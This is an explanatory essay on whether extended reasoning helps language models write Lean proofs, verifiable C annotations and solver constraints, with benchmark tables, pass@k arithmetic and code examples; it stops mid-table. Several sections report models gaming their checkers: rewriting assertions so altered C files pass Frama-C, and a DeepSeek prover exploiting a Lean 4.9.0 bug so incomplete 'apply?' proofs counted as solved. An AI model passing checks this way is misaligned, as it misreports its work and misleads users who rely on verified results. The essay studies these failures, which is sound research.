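# Extended reasoning versus direct generation when a formal solver checks the output

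## What is being compared, and what does a formal checker change?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the text is in a formal language, another program, called a checker, can judge it by fixed rules. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts or rejects mathematical proofs. Frama-C, a program verifier, tests whether the annotations on a C program establish a stated property of it. Z3, an SMT solver, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together and, if so, finds values that satisfy them.

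Many current models can produce formal output in two ways. In direct generation, the model writes the output without first writing a separate reasoning trace. In thinking, the model first writes a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, in which it tries approaches, backtracks and tests intermediate results. It then writes the formal output, and only that output goes to the checker.

Generating a reasoning trace takes time and money, and it is less clearly worthwhile with a checker, because a wrong attempt does little harm when a program can reject it in seconds and the user can ask for another. Researchers have compared extended reasoning with direct generation in formal proof, program verification and translation into solver languages, with conflicting results. The results differ partly because each group switched off different things to get direct generation, and partly because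 their checkers tested different things.

### Four meanings of "no reasoning"

The cleanest comparison runs the same weights with thinking on and with thinking off. Models that allow this, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, are called hybrid models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a flag in the user's message or a software setting turns thinking off, and the answer then starts after an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 learned during training to respond directly after this empty block.

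Even with thinking turned off, a model can still reason in its visible answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition. With thinking on, it got 63% right and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per answer. With thinking off, it got 24% right and averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, a second language model, acting as judge, found reasoning in the visible part of 92–100% of the thinking-off answers. Those benchmarks lend themselves to worked solutions. A request for bare code probably leaves less room for reasoning, though a model can still reason in comments or in prose before the code.

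A second method fills in the thinking block of a reasoning model whose thinking can't be turned off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) did this with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The resulting prompt can be the same as a hybrid model's prompt with thinking off. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and video, the two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models. For several other hybrids, they differ by a flag or a line about reasoning effort, and those hybrids scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty thinking block than with thinking turned off.

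Other studies compare two separately trained models, one for thinking and one, usually labelled "instruct", for following instructions without a thinking block. Qwen itself moved to this arrangement in July 2025, a reversal that Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*. However, the instruct models can still do what amounts to thinking. According to Qwen's documentation, the 2507 instruct models may reason step by step unprompted on complex tasks, and the recommended output length is 16,384 tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct used 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and got 63% correct. Two separately trained models also differ in more than their use of a trace.

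In its weakest sense, direct generation means only that the prompt omits "think step by step", the instruction once used to draw reasoning out of models. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, left it out for all six of their models because most of them reason without it. However, their prompt for writing code asked for reasoning before the script, so even the two models without a thinking mode were asked to reason. The wording of a prompt is therefore poor evidence of direct generation, and token counts are better evidence.

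### Testing a finished certificate

Checkers do two different jobs. One is to test a certificate, an object whose correctness a machine can confirm without any information about how it was produced. A Lean proof is the standard example. Lean users build proofs with tactics, small programs that search for the next steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust the tactics, because a tactic must produce a complete proof, which Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks. The kernel applies the same rules to a language model's proof, whether the model reasoned for an hour or guessed.

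A loop invariant is a smaller certificate. It is a statement that holds every time a program reaches the top of a loop, and verifiers need one because they cannot run a loop for every possible input. Here is a C function that counts up to n, annotated in ACSL, the specification language that Frama-C reads:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0; */
void count(int n) {
  int i = 0;
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
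      loop assigns i; */
  while (i < n) { i = i + 1; }
  //@ assert i == n;
}
```

The goal is the assertion on the last line of the body. The language model supplies the invariant, 0 <= i <= n, and a note that the loop changes only i. The verifier generates three proof obligations from these.

1. Entry: before the first pass i is 0, and n is at least 0, so 0 <= i <= n holds.
2. Preservation: suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more, which means i < n. Since these are whole numbers, i + 1 is at most n, and the invariant holds again.
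3. Exit: when the loop stops, i < n is false. Together with i <= n this forces i = n, which is the assertion.

Small changes to the invariant make it fail. The invariant 0 <= i < n fails on entry when n is 0. The invariant 0 <= i is true throughout and passes the entry and preservation tests, but it is too weak for the exit test because it allows i to be larger than n. *CASP* (2025), a dataset of verified C code, lists both wrong and weak invariants among its common errors. It also lists timeouts. Because a timeout does not show that the invariant is false, acceptance is stronger evidence than rejection.

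A formal checker can still accept an answer to the wrong question if the language model can edit the question. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to annotate C programs and return the whole file. In one case, the assertion required every element of an array to be zero. The model rewrote it to allow some elements to be one, and the file passed. This is a failure of faithfulness, in which the accepted output addresses an altered or easier problem. Xu and colleagues checked for such changes mechanically by comparing the code and assertions before and after. For Lean proofs, the comparator tool similarly guarantees that the accepted theorem matches a trusted statement and rests only on permitted axioms. Someone still has to write that trusted statement correctly, as the Lean reference manual warns.

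### Solving what the language model wrote

The other job begins with a problem in ordinary language and no certificate. The language model translates the problem into constraints, a step called formalization, and the solver finds the answer. In *SatLM* (2023), an early example, the language model only writes the specification, and the solver does both the planning and the calculation.

Suppose Ana and Ben need an hour together between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Ana is busy from 9:00 to 12:00 and Ben from 13:00 to 16:00. In Z3's Python interface, with whole hours for simplicity:

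```python
from z3 import Int, Optimize, Or
s = Int("s")                        # start of the meeting
opt = Optimize()
opt.add(s >= 9, s + 1 <= 17)        # working day
opt.add(Or(s + 1 <= 9, s >= 12))    # Ana busy 9 to 12
opt.add(Or(s + 1 <= 13, s >= 16))   # Ben busy 13 to 16
opt.minimize(s)
opt.check()
print(opt.model()[s])
```

Each line with "Or" requires the meeting to end before the busy period begins or to start after it ends. Z3 returns 12, which is correct. If the language model misreads Ana's calendar and writes 11 instead of 12, Z3 returns 11, which satisfies every constraint in the program but puts the meeting in Ana's last busy hour. Nothing in the run compares the constraints with the sentence about Ana, so the error goes undetected. If the model had written 17 instead, Z3 would have reported that no solution exists, and the user would at least have known that something was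 wrong.

Slips like this also occur outside toy examples. Amonkar and colleagues examined programs by hand and found one that put a meeting at 9:16 instead of 9:18 and another that treated a start time as an end time. They could catch wrong plans because they had annotated every constraint in their test problems, but an ordinary user doesn't have such a list.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems. They ran the programs on 4,577 instances and checked the results with an independent verifier. When the programs used a constraint solver and the prompt asked only for correctness, 7.5% to 16% of the returned solutions failed verification, depending on the model and the modeling language.

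The same solver can do different jobs in different experiments, so its name alone doesn't identify its role. Z3, for example, can test an invariant as one of the provers that Frama-C uses to check its proof obligations, or it can schedule a meeting. The language model writes the question for Z3 in the scheduling case, whereas the question comes from outside the model in the invariant case.

### What repeated attempts are worth

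The usual measure in this field is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes, averaged over problems. Running exactly k attempts and recording whether any passed gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n of attempts, count the c that pass, and compute for each problem

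pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-attempt selections that contain only failures.

Suppose Lean accepts three of ten attempts at a theorem. Pass@1 is then 0.3. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The proper formula needs independent attempts, and the number of attempts (n) must be reasonably large relative to the number picked (k), as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. The second condition is often not met in practice. For example, Xu and colleagues drew 32 attempts per program and report pass@32, which for any one program can only be 0 or 1.

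Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score of someone who makes k attempts and has an oracle to pick the best. For formal proofs, Lean can serve as that oracle, so a user who runs it on each attempt and keeps one that passes achieves pass@k in full. Without a checker, somebody has to find the correct attempt among the k. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of OpenAI's early code model Codex solved 77.5% of a set of programming problems when the attempt was selected using unit tests, but 44.5% when it was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

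The gap can grow much wider. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times on mathematics word problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or by a trained reward model's score, the largest improvement from any method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

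An unreliable checker falls in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance of selecting it, and derives a ceiling on the product. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, the checker accepts correct attempts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the user submits a random accepted attempt. The chance of success on that problem cannot exceed pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), however many attempts the user makes. If a model is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts all correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 69%, compared with 100% if the checker accepts no wrong attempts.

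The distinction between a checker's two jobs therefore matters for the comparison, because f can differ greatly between them. Lean with a fixed theorem statement has f at or very near zero. A solver that runs whatever constraints it receives can have a large f, because it accepts every mistranslation that has a solution. Ten formalizations of Ana and Ben's problem might return a mixture of 11s and 12s, and Z3 would accept them all. A researcher with an answer key can still compute pass@k, but a user without one can't tell which answers are correct.

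### The case for each mode

Thinking raises the chance that any single attempt succeeds, sometimes by a lot. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid model Qwen3-235B-A22B on hard reasoning tasks and found 18.9% correct with thinking off and 55.5% with it on. The tasks favor thinking by design, because the benchmark kept only those on which a much smaller thinking model beat this same model with thinking off. Still, on some problems a model almost never succeeds without thinking, and more attempts help little. A better first attempt matters even more when the checker cannot detect a mistranslation, because extra attempts then produce more wrong answers that look correct.

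In the same test, thinking used about 12,000 tokens per problem and direct generation about 1,500, so direct generation could make about eight attempts with the tokens thinking used for one. If a direct attempt solves a problem with probability p, an attempt with thinking solves it with probability q, and thinking uses r times as many tokens, then direct generation is more likely to solve the problem with the same number of tokens when 1 − (1 − p)^r > q. This assumes a perfect checker and independent attempts. With p = 18.9% and r = 8, direct generation would succeed 81% of the time, well above the 55.5% for thinking.

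That calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard, which is badly wrong in general. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% after ten tries if difficulty were uniform. Iyengar calculates 61% from the actual solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. At the other extreme, direct generation would always solve 18.9% of the problems and never solve the rest, so eight attempts would solve no more than one. The average success rates and token counts in the Qwen3 example are therefore compatible with direct generation solving anywhere from 19% to 81% of the problems in eight attempts, a range that includes thinking's 55.5%.

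## Does thinking help a model write formal proofs?

Thinking has usually helped models write formal proofs. The most detailed comparison is in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek that can write a Lean proof directly or after a reasoning trace. With the same number of attempts, the prover solved more problems with thinking on almost every benchmark. The one large exception is at least partly due to a bug in the version of Lean that checked the proofs.

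### Writing a whole proof at once

Language models write Lean proofs in two main ways. A step-by-step prover proposes one tactic, runs it, reads the goals that remain and proposes the next. A whole-proof generator writes the complete proof before Lean checks it. This requires much less communication between the model and Lean, but as Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, the model has to write later tactics without seeing what the earlier ones did. If it is wrong about which goals remain after line 5, the rest of the proof may be useless.

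A plan made beforehand could reduce that risk. Suppose the theorem is that two real numbers with a sum of 2 have a product of at most 1. A model could start with this outline:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_le_one (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 2) : x * y ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 4 * (x * y) = (x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2 := by sorry
  have h3 : x * y ≤ 1 := by sorry
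  exact h3
```

Each "have" line states an intermediate claim, and "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the outline but warns that it is incomplete. The remaining problems are small. h1 holds because squares are never negative, the tactic "ring" proves h2 by routine algebra, and h3 follows from replacing x + y with 2 in h2. Without an outline, the model has to find the identity in h2 while writing tactics, or try one of Lean's more powerful tactics, which might work without it.

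Xin and colleagues had noticed that provers often strung together powerful tactics to force a result. For their 2024 prover, they therefore had a larger model add comments in ordinary language to the training proofs, with a full solution at the start and notes before individual tactics. They then prompted the prover in two ways, one asking for such comments and one not.

The comments helped only slightly. Xin and colleagues measured pass@128 on miniF2F, which consists mostly of school competition problems, and on ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks. After supervised training, the prover solved 50.4% of miniF2F with comments and 49.8% without, and 15.9% of ProofNet either way. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 51.6% and 50.5% on miniF2F, and 18.2% and 17.5% on ProofNet. With standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, some of these differences could be noise. The prover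 also had only 2,048 tokens for the comments and the proof together, which left little room for reasoning traces like those of later models.

### How DeepSeek trained one prover in two modes

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes in two sizes, 7B and 671B (7 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network). Each is a hybrid model, and the prompt sets the mode. For direct generation, the prompt contains the theorem and an instruction to complete the Lean code. For thinking, it also includes an instruction to write a detailed proof plan before the code.

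DeepSeek first trained the direct mode, using expert iteration. In each round, the current version of the model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve, Lean checks the attempts, and the accepted proofs join the training data for the next version. DeepSeek started with the direct mode because short proofs are quick to produce and check, which makes each round faster.

DeepSeek then used some of the problems that direct generation had failed to solve to make the examples for the thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, analyzed a theorem in ordinary language and wrote an outline like the one above, with "sorry" after every claim. A 7B prover worked on the claims one at a time and could assume the earlier ones while proving the later ones. If it proved them all, the pieces formed a complete proof of a theorem that the same prover had failed to prove in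 one go. DeepSeek attached this proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a worked example that runs from informal analysis through an outline to an accepted proof.

Ren and colleagues collected only hundreds of these examples, which they call cold-start data because they give reinforcement learning a starting point. They trained the 671B model on these examples and the much shorter direct proofs from expert iteration. They also used the intermediate claims as separate theorems, which gave the direct mode easier problems to practice on.

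In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem in a batch of 256. An accepted proof earned a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. The proofs often strayed from the outlines in their traces, so early in this stage DeepSeek added a consistency reward, which penalized a proof for leaving out claims from its outline. In the example above, a correct one-line proof by a powerful tactic would incur the penalty because it would omit h1 and h2. According to Ren and colleagues, the consistency reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures.

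A sample in the paper shows the link between plan and proof. The problem, from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all whole numbers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The trace works through the cases over several pages, correcting one wrong equation but leaving another arithmetic error uncorrected. It then lists four claims, all of which reappear in the Lean proof. The proof handles the miscalculated case differently, so the error does not affect it.

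DeepSeek built the 7B model by training an older base model on outputs the 671B model had produced during reinforcement learning and on direct proofs from expert iteration. It then put the 7B model through the same reinforcement learning stage.

The two modes use the same weights but did not get the same training. Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to improve the thinking mode, and they report no version in which the direct mode received equivalent training. Some of the advantage of thinking may therefore come from the additional training. Xin and colleagues used both prompts in reinforcement learning and found a much smaller difference, but their prover also wrote much less reasoning, so comparing the two projects can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the amount of reasoning.

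### What thinking added

The table gives results for three benchmarks. The hardest, PutnamBench, consists of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. For PutnamBench, the table shows the number of problems solved out of 658.

| Benchmark | Attempts | 7B direct | 7B thinking | 671B direct | 671B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
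| | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| | 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet | 32 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 30.5% |
| | 128 | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 33.6% |
| | 1,024 | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 32 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| | 128 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| | 1,024 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 49 |

The models solved more problems with thinking in every comparison except that of the 7B model on PutnamBench. On ProverBench, a smaller test of 325 problems assembled by DeepSeek, the 671B model solved 59.1% with thinking and 52.3% without, and the 7B model solved 51.7% and 49.5%, all with 512 attempts per problem. On combinatorics problems from CombiBench, another smaller test, the 671B model solved 12 with thinking and 9 without, and the 7B model solved 10 and 8, all with 16 attempts per problem.

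Many retries with a perfect checker did not make up for the lack of thinking. For the 671B model on miniF2F, thinking led direct generation by 2.4 points after one attempt, 8.6 after 32 and 10.6 after 8,192. Of the benchmark's 244 problems, thinking had by then solved at least 26 that direct generation had not. For the 7B model, the lead rose from 3 points to between 7 and 8, then stayed at about 7. If thinking only made success more frequent on problems that direct generation would eventually solve, the lead would have narrowed with more attempts.

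However, for the same number of attempts, the models used far more tokens with thinking than without. On miniF2F, the 7B model averaged 443 tokens per direct attempt and 4,489 per attempt with thinking, about ten times as many. The 671B model averaged 762 and 6,752, nearly nine times as many.

With a very small budget, making several direct attempts cancels the advantage of thinking. Ren and colleagues do not report pass@10, but their scores for 1 and 32 attempts give a minimum. Each additional attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so the curve lies above a straight line between those two scores. Ten direct attempts by the 7B model would solve at least 59.1% of miniF2F, and probably several points more, compared with 58.6% for one attempt with thinking. Eight direct attempts by the 671B model would solve at least 62.7%, compared with 61.9%.

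With larger budgets, thinking does better even after this adjustment. The 671B model solved 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts with thinking and 78.3% in 8,192 direct attempts, which used about 29 times as many tokens. The 7B model did about as well in 32 attempts with thinking as in 8,192 direct attempts, which used 25 times as many tokens.

Ren and colleagues noticed that the larger model often put short comments in its direct proofs, such as a note that the next step uses the triple-angle identity for cosine. They suggest that these comments resemble implicit reasoning. If the comments helped, direct generation without them would have done worse.

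The advantage doesn't hold for every model. Ma and colleagues filled in the thinking block of a general reasoning model so that it would answer directly, and found that it did about as well on miniF2F and ProofNet as it did with thinking.

### The exception on PutnamBench

With 1,024 attempts at each PutnamBench problem, the 7B model solved 23 problems directly and 11 with thinking. The 671B model solved 16 directly. Ren and colleagues attributed the smaller model's result to a skill it had acquired during reinforcement learning. It solved 13 problems that the larger model did not, and its proofs often used Cardinal.toNat, which converts the size of a set into an ordinary whole number. The paper's appendix includes two of these proofs.

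Lean users worked out within days that neither of the two supposed proofs was complete, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat forum. Wang Jingting pointed out that both relied on a tactic called "apply?" and seemed to establish nothing else of substance. The tactic searches Lean's library for theorems that might help and lists them. If none of them completes the proof, it fills the gap with "sorry". Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete.

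One of them concerns an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two rows add up to zero. The task is to show that if the table contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The printed proof rewrites ab and n using Cardinal.toNat and leaves the inequality between them, which is the whole problem, to "apply?". It never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

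Lean should have flagged the gap. It normally warns that a theorem "uses sorry", and DeepSeek's script apparently relied on such messages. Huajian Xin, the first author of the 2024 paper, said in Jiang's thread that the earlier prover's script had worked this way and that the new one should be the same. Thomas Zhu traced the missing warning to a fault in Lean 4.9.0:

1. Cardinal.toNat left a technical parameter of the proof, called a universe level, undetermined.
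2. When "apply?" then found no way to finish the proof, Lean suppressed the errors and warnings that should have followed.
3. Lean also failed to add the theorem to its store of proved results, so the kernel never examined it.

A script that searched Lean's output for error messages therefore found none. Zhu could trigger the same fault with a two-step "proof" of False, a statement that no sound system can prove.

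Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, stresses that the fault was in Lean's front end, the part that reads proofs and reports messages, and that newer versions had already fixed it. The kernel accepted nothing false, because the theorem never reached it. A routine extra check would have exposed the problem. When a user requests the list of axioms the theorem depends on, Lean reports that no such theorem exists.

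Lean's near-zero rate of false acceptance thus applies to the kernel, and an experiment benefits only if its script ensures that the kernel has checked the right theorem. Even a rare loophole matters when a model makes many attempts. If a worthless proof gets through once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false success on a problem is about 3% with 32 attempts and 64% with 1,024. With more attempts, the 7B model's PutnamBench score rose from 11 to 15 to 23 with direct generation, and from 9 to 10 to 11 with thinking. The steeper rise with direct generation could reflect false successes, but the pattern is only suggestive, since sound proofs also accumulate with more attempts.

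The training could have encouraged the habit. Expert iteration and reinforcement learning both count any proof the checker accepts as a success, so a worthless proof that passes counts as much as a real one. A commenter in Rute's thread expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to use such a loophole once it found one, and recommended using the strictest available check during training.

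The number of false solutions among the 23 direct ones is not publicly known, so the result can't be counted for either mode. According to posts from August 2025 in Jiang's thread, a revised version of the paper acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but the posts give no exact number. If all 13 solutions that the larger model lacked were false and the other 10 were sound, direct generation would have solved 10 problems, compared with 11 for thinking. If only a few were false, direct generation would still be well ahead.

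The larger model's results held up much better. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had relayed the suspicion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". In June 2025, George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, checked all 49 of the 671B model's proofs with SafeVerify, a stricter checking program, and they all passed. But he found that two of the 49 theorem statements contained mistakes that made them much too easy. After those statements were corrected, the count became 47 of 657.

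Forum members also checked the proofs that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F. All 217 proofs for the test problems, which correspond to the larger model's 88.9%, passed. One proof for a separate set of validation problems used the "apply?" trick. DeepSeek later withdrew that proof and lowered the 671B model's validation score by one problem, which suggests that the larger model had also used the trick at least once.

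These checks covered the larger model's solutions with thinking. Checking its direct proofs the same way could only have lowered the direct scores, so the model would still do better with thinking on both miniF2F and PutnamBench. On PutnamBench, it solved 47 problems with thinking and at most 16 without.

### Provers since DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Much smaller provers have since overtaken DeepSeek's. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (ICLR 2026) reports 84.6% on miniF2F at pass@32 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 88.1% for one with 32 billion, without using Lean's error messages. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.1% with 4 billion parameters and 93.0% with 32 billion, though the last figure is the model's best result and may not be at 32 attempts. The 32-billion model also solved 93 of 672 PutnamBench problems. These gains reflect better training data and methods, and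 they don't isolate the effect of thinking.

Leang and colleagues list long traces among the main reasons that provers are expensive to train and run, and they limited each training example to 8,192 tokens. When a trace and its proof together exceeded the limit, they dropped the trace and kept the proof. This worked substantially better than cutting examples off at the limit or throwing the long ones away, and about as well as training without the limit. A prover can evidently learn from a mixture of proofs with and without traces, but this experiment doesn't test whether it can prove something new without a trace.

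The strongest results come from systems that use far more computation on each problem. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of 672 PutnamBench problems by December 22, 2025, and the company reports averages of about five hours and $54 per solved problem. Another company, Axiom, published Lean proofs for the 2025 Putnam competition on Lean's package index, along with the time and tokens its prover used. Problem B6 took 494 minutes and 21 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many tokens as an average attempt with thinking by DeepSeek's 671B model. Problem B4 took only 249,000 tokens, although its proof is slightly longer (1,061 lines, compared with 1,019 for B6), so a proof's length is a poor guide to the work needed to find it. Neither company's figures include a direct-generation control, so they don't show how much of that work had to be reasoning.

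## Does thinking help a model annotate programs so that they can be verified?

Thinking usually helps models annotate programs, often by more than it helps them in Lean. In the largest comparison, which covers 630 C programs, all five models did better with thinking on, whether they had one attempt or 32. In circuit design, a related task, GPT-5.5 solved eleven times as many problems with extended reasoning as with none. The main exception is a small model that did worse on Rust programs with thinking on, under a score that gives partial credit for wrong annotations.

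### Why invariants are hard to write

A Lean prover writes the proof itself, whereas a model that annotates a C program writes only hints, which Frama-C and solvers such as Z3 and Alt-Ergo use to try to prove the program's assertion. Some hints are function contracts, which state what callers must ensure, what the function guarantees when it returns and which memory it may change. When one function calls another, Frama-C relies on the called function's contract and does not look at its code. Loops also need invariants, which cause most of the difficulty.

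Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give a short example. For some positive m, the program changes a by 1, up or down, m times. The assertion is that a ends up between −m and m. In slightly condensed form, with invariants that work:

```c
int a = 0, j;
/*@ loop invariant 1 <= j <= m + 1;
    loop invariant -(j - 1) <= a <= j - 1;
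    loop assigns a, j; */
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++) {
  if (unknown()) a++; else a--;
}
//@ assert -m <= a <= m;
```

GPT-4o found the relation between a and j but left out the upper limit on j. Frama-C could then prove only that j was greater than m when the loop ended, not that it was exactly m + 1, so it could not bound a. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were too weak, it replaced the relation with the assertion itself, −m <= a <= m. That assertion is true throughout every run, but it fails the preservation test because the verifier must consider every state the invariant allows. In one such state, a already equals m early in the loop, and another pass could take it to m + 1.

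Models often fall back on restating the goal as the invariant. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 cases in which the verifier timed out, and in 19 of them the model's invariant was identical to the assertion.

Preservation seems to be the hardest of the three conditions. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked GPT-4o to satisfy each condition separately. Its success rate was 45% for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. They tested no reasoning model, but the result suggests that thinking might help by letting the model work through a few passes of the loop and test a candidate invariant before answering.

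### Five models with thinking on and off

Xu and colleagues gave each model the instructions and the program, and the model returned an annotated file without seeing any error messages. They used 630 programs, 270 from two older benchmarks and GitHub and 360 from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. They separated the two groups because models might have seen the older programs in training. The newer programs are also harder on average, so a lower score on them does not show how much a model had memorized. Wei and colleagues, who also used SV-COMP programs, note that these may have appeared in training data, though without the invariants, so models may have seen programs in the newer group too.

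Each model made 32 attempts per program in each mode. The table gives the percentage of programs solved, first with direct generation and then with thinking. It counts only files in which the model left the program and its assertions intact.

| Model | Older, pass@1 | Older, pass@5 | Older, pass@32 | Newer, pass@1 | Newer, pass@5 | Newer, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.6 → 30.5 | 38.3 → 62.7 | 51.1 → 88.5 | 2.9 → 13.6 | 6.3 → 25.0 | 11.7 → 39.2 |
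| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 → 30.3 | 43.1 → 59.9 | 60.7 → 82.2 | 2.1 → 4.7 | 4.8 → 13.1 | 8.3 → 25.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 17.2 → 27.1 | 37.5 → 62.5 | 57.4 → 91.1 | 7.4 → 12.3 | 20.7 → 27.4 | 35.8 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.5 → 34.9 | 21.4 → 61.5 | 31.1 → 78.9 | 1.9 → 7.4 | 5.5 → 20.9 | 10.0 → 38.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 → 27.4 | 13.8 → 52.2 | 25.2 → 73.3 | 0.3 → 7.4 | 1.3 → 19.8 | 5.3 → 34.7 |

Every model did better with thinking. Four of the five are hybrids, but the Qwen3-235B row compares separate instruct and thinking models, so part of its large gain could come from differences in training. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B used only about 200 tokens per attempt, which left little room for reasoning in the visible answer. This was much closer to true direct generation than Qwen3-8B's output with thinking off on competition mathematics.

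Xu and colleagues stress relative gains, which run as high as 2,466%. Qwen3-32B made that gain on the newer programs, where its pass@1 rate rose from 0.29% to 7.44%, or from about 33 successful attempts to about 857 out of 11,520. In percentage points, four of the five models gained more at pass@1 on the older programs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gained more on the newer ones.

They also conclude that smaller models benefit more from thinking. The two smallest models in the table did gain the most on the older programs, but both are Qwen models, and at pass@1 the 235B pair gained slightly more than the 32B model (23 points versus 21). The two smallest models were also the weakest without thinking, which may explain their gains just as well as size does.

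As with DeepSeek's Lean prover, direct generation did not catch up when given more attempts. On the older programs, thinking led by 6 to 23 points with one attempt and by 21 to 48 points with 32. In eight of the ten combinations of model and program group, thinking solved more programs in five attempts than direct generation did in 32. But an attempt with thinking uses many more tokens, so these figures don't show which mode would solve more programs with the same number of tokens.

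Loop invariants were the most common source of error in failed files, and models left out necessary annotations more often than they added superfluous ones. In one failed attempt with thinking, the program filled an array with square numbers, then used a final loop that only read the array and asserted that each entry was a square. The model wrote no annotations for that loop, so Frama-C had no bounds on the index and could not prove the assertion. The error counts are rough because Xu and colleagues compared the text of each annotation with a reference solution. A correct annotation worded differently from the reference would count as one missing annotation and one superfluous one.

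### Files that pass because the model changed them

Xu and colleagues checked for altered programs and assertions by parsing the original and returned files into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure but not its layout. They counted a file as faithful only if the two trees matched and every original assertion remained.

Some of the changes were harmless. For example, one model turned a global variable into a macro, which affected neither the program's results nor the proof. Other changes, like the weakened assertion about an array of zeros, made the problem easier.

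Excluding altered files lowered scores by roughly a fifth overall. For the nine models that Xu and colleagues ran without thinking, average pass@1 fell from 23.7% to 17.9% on the older programs and from 4.6% to 3.0% on the newer ones. For the six they ran with thinking, it fell from 38.1% to 30.8% and from 12.4% to 10.2%. The exclusions matter less when a model has many attempts, since one faithful success is enough. With 32 attempts at the older programs, the average with thinking fell only from 87.5% to 84.0%. Thinking also scored higher in every paired comparison before the exclusions, so its advantage does not depend on the faithfulness test.

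The next table shows how often the models altered files, again with direct generation first and thinking second. The last two columns, calculated from the pass@1 scores before and after the test, show what share of the files that Frama-C accepted had been altered.

| Model | All files, older | All files, newer | Accepted files, older | Accepted files, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% → 23% | 30% → 34% | 21% → 21% | 29% → 15% |
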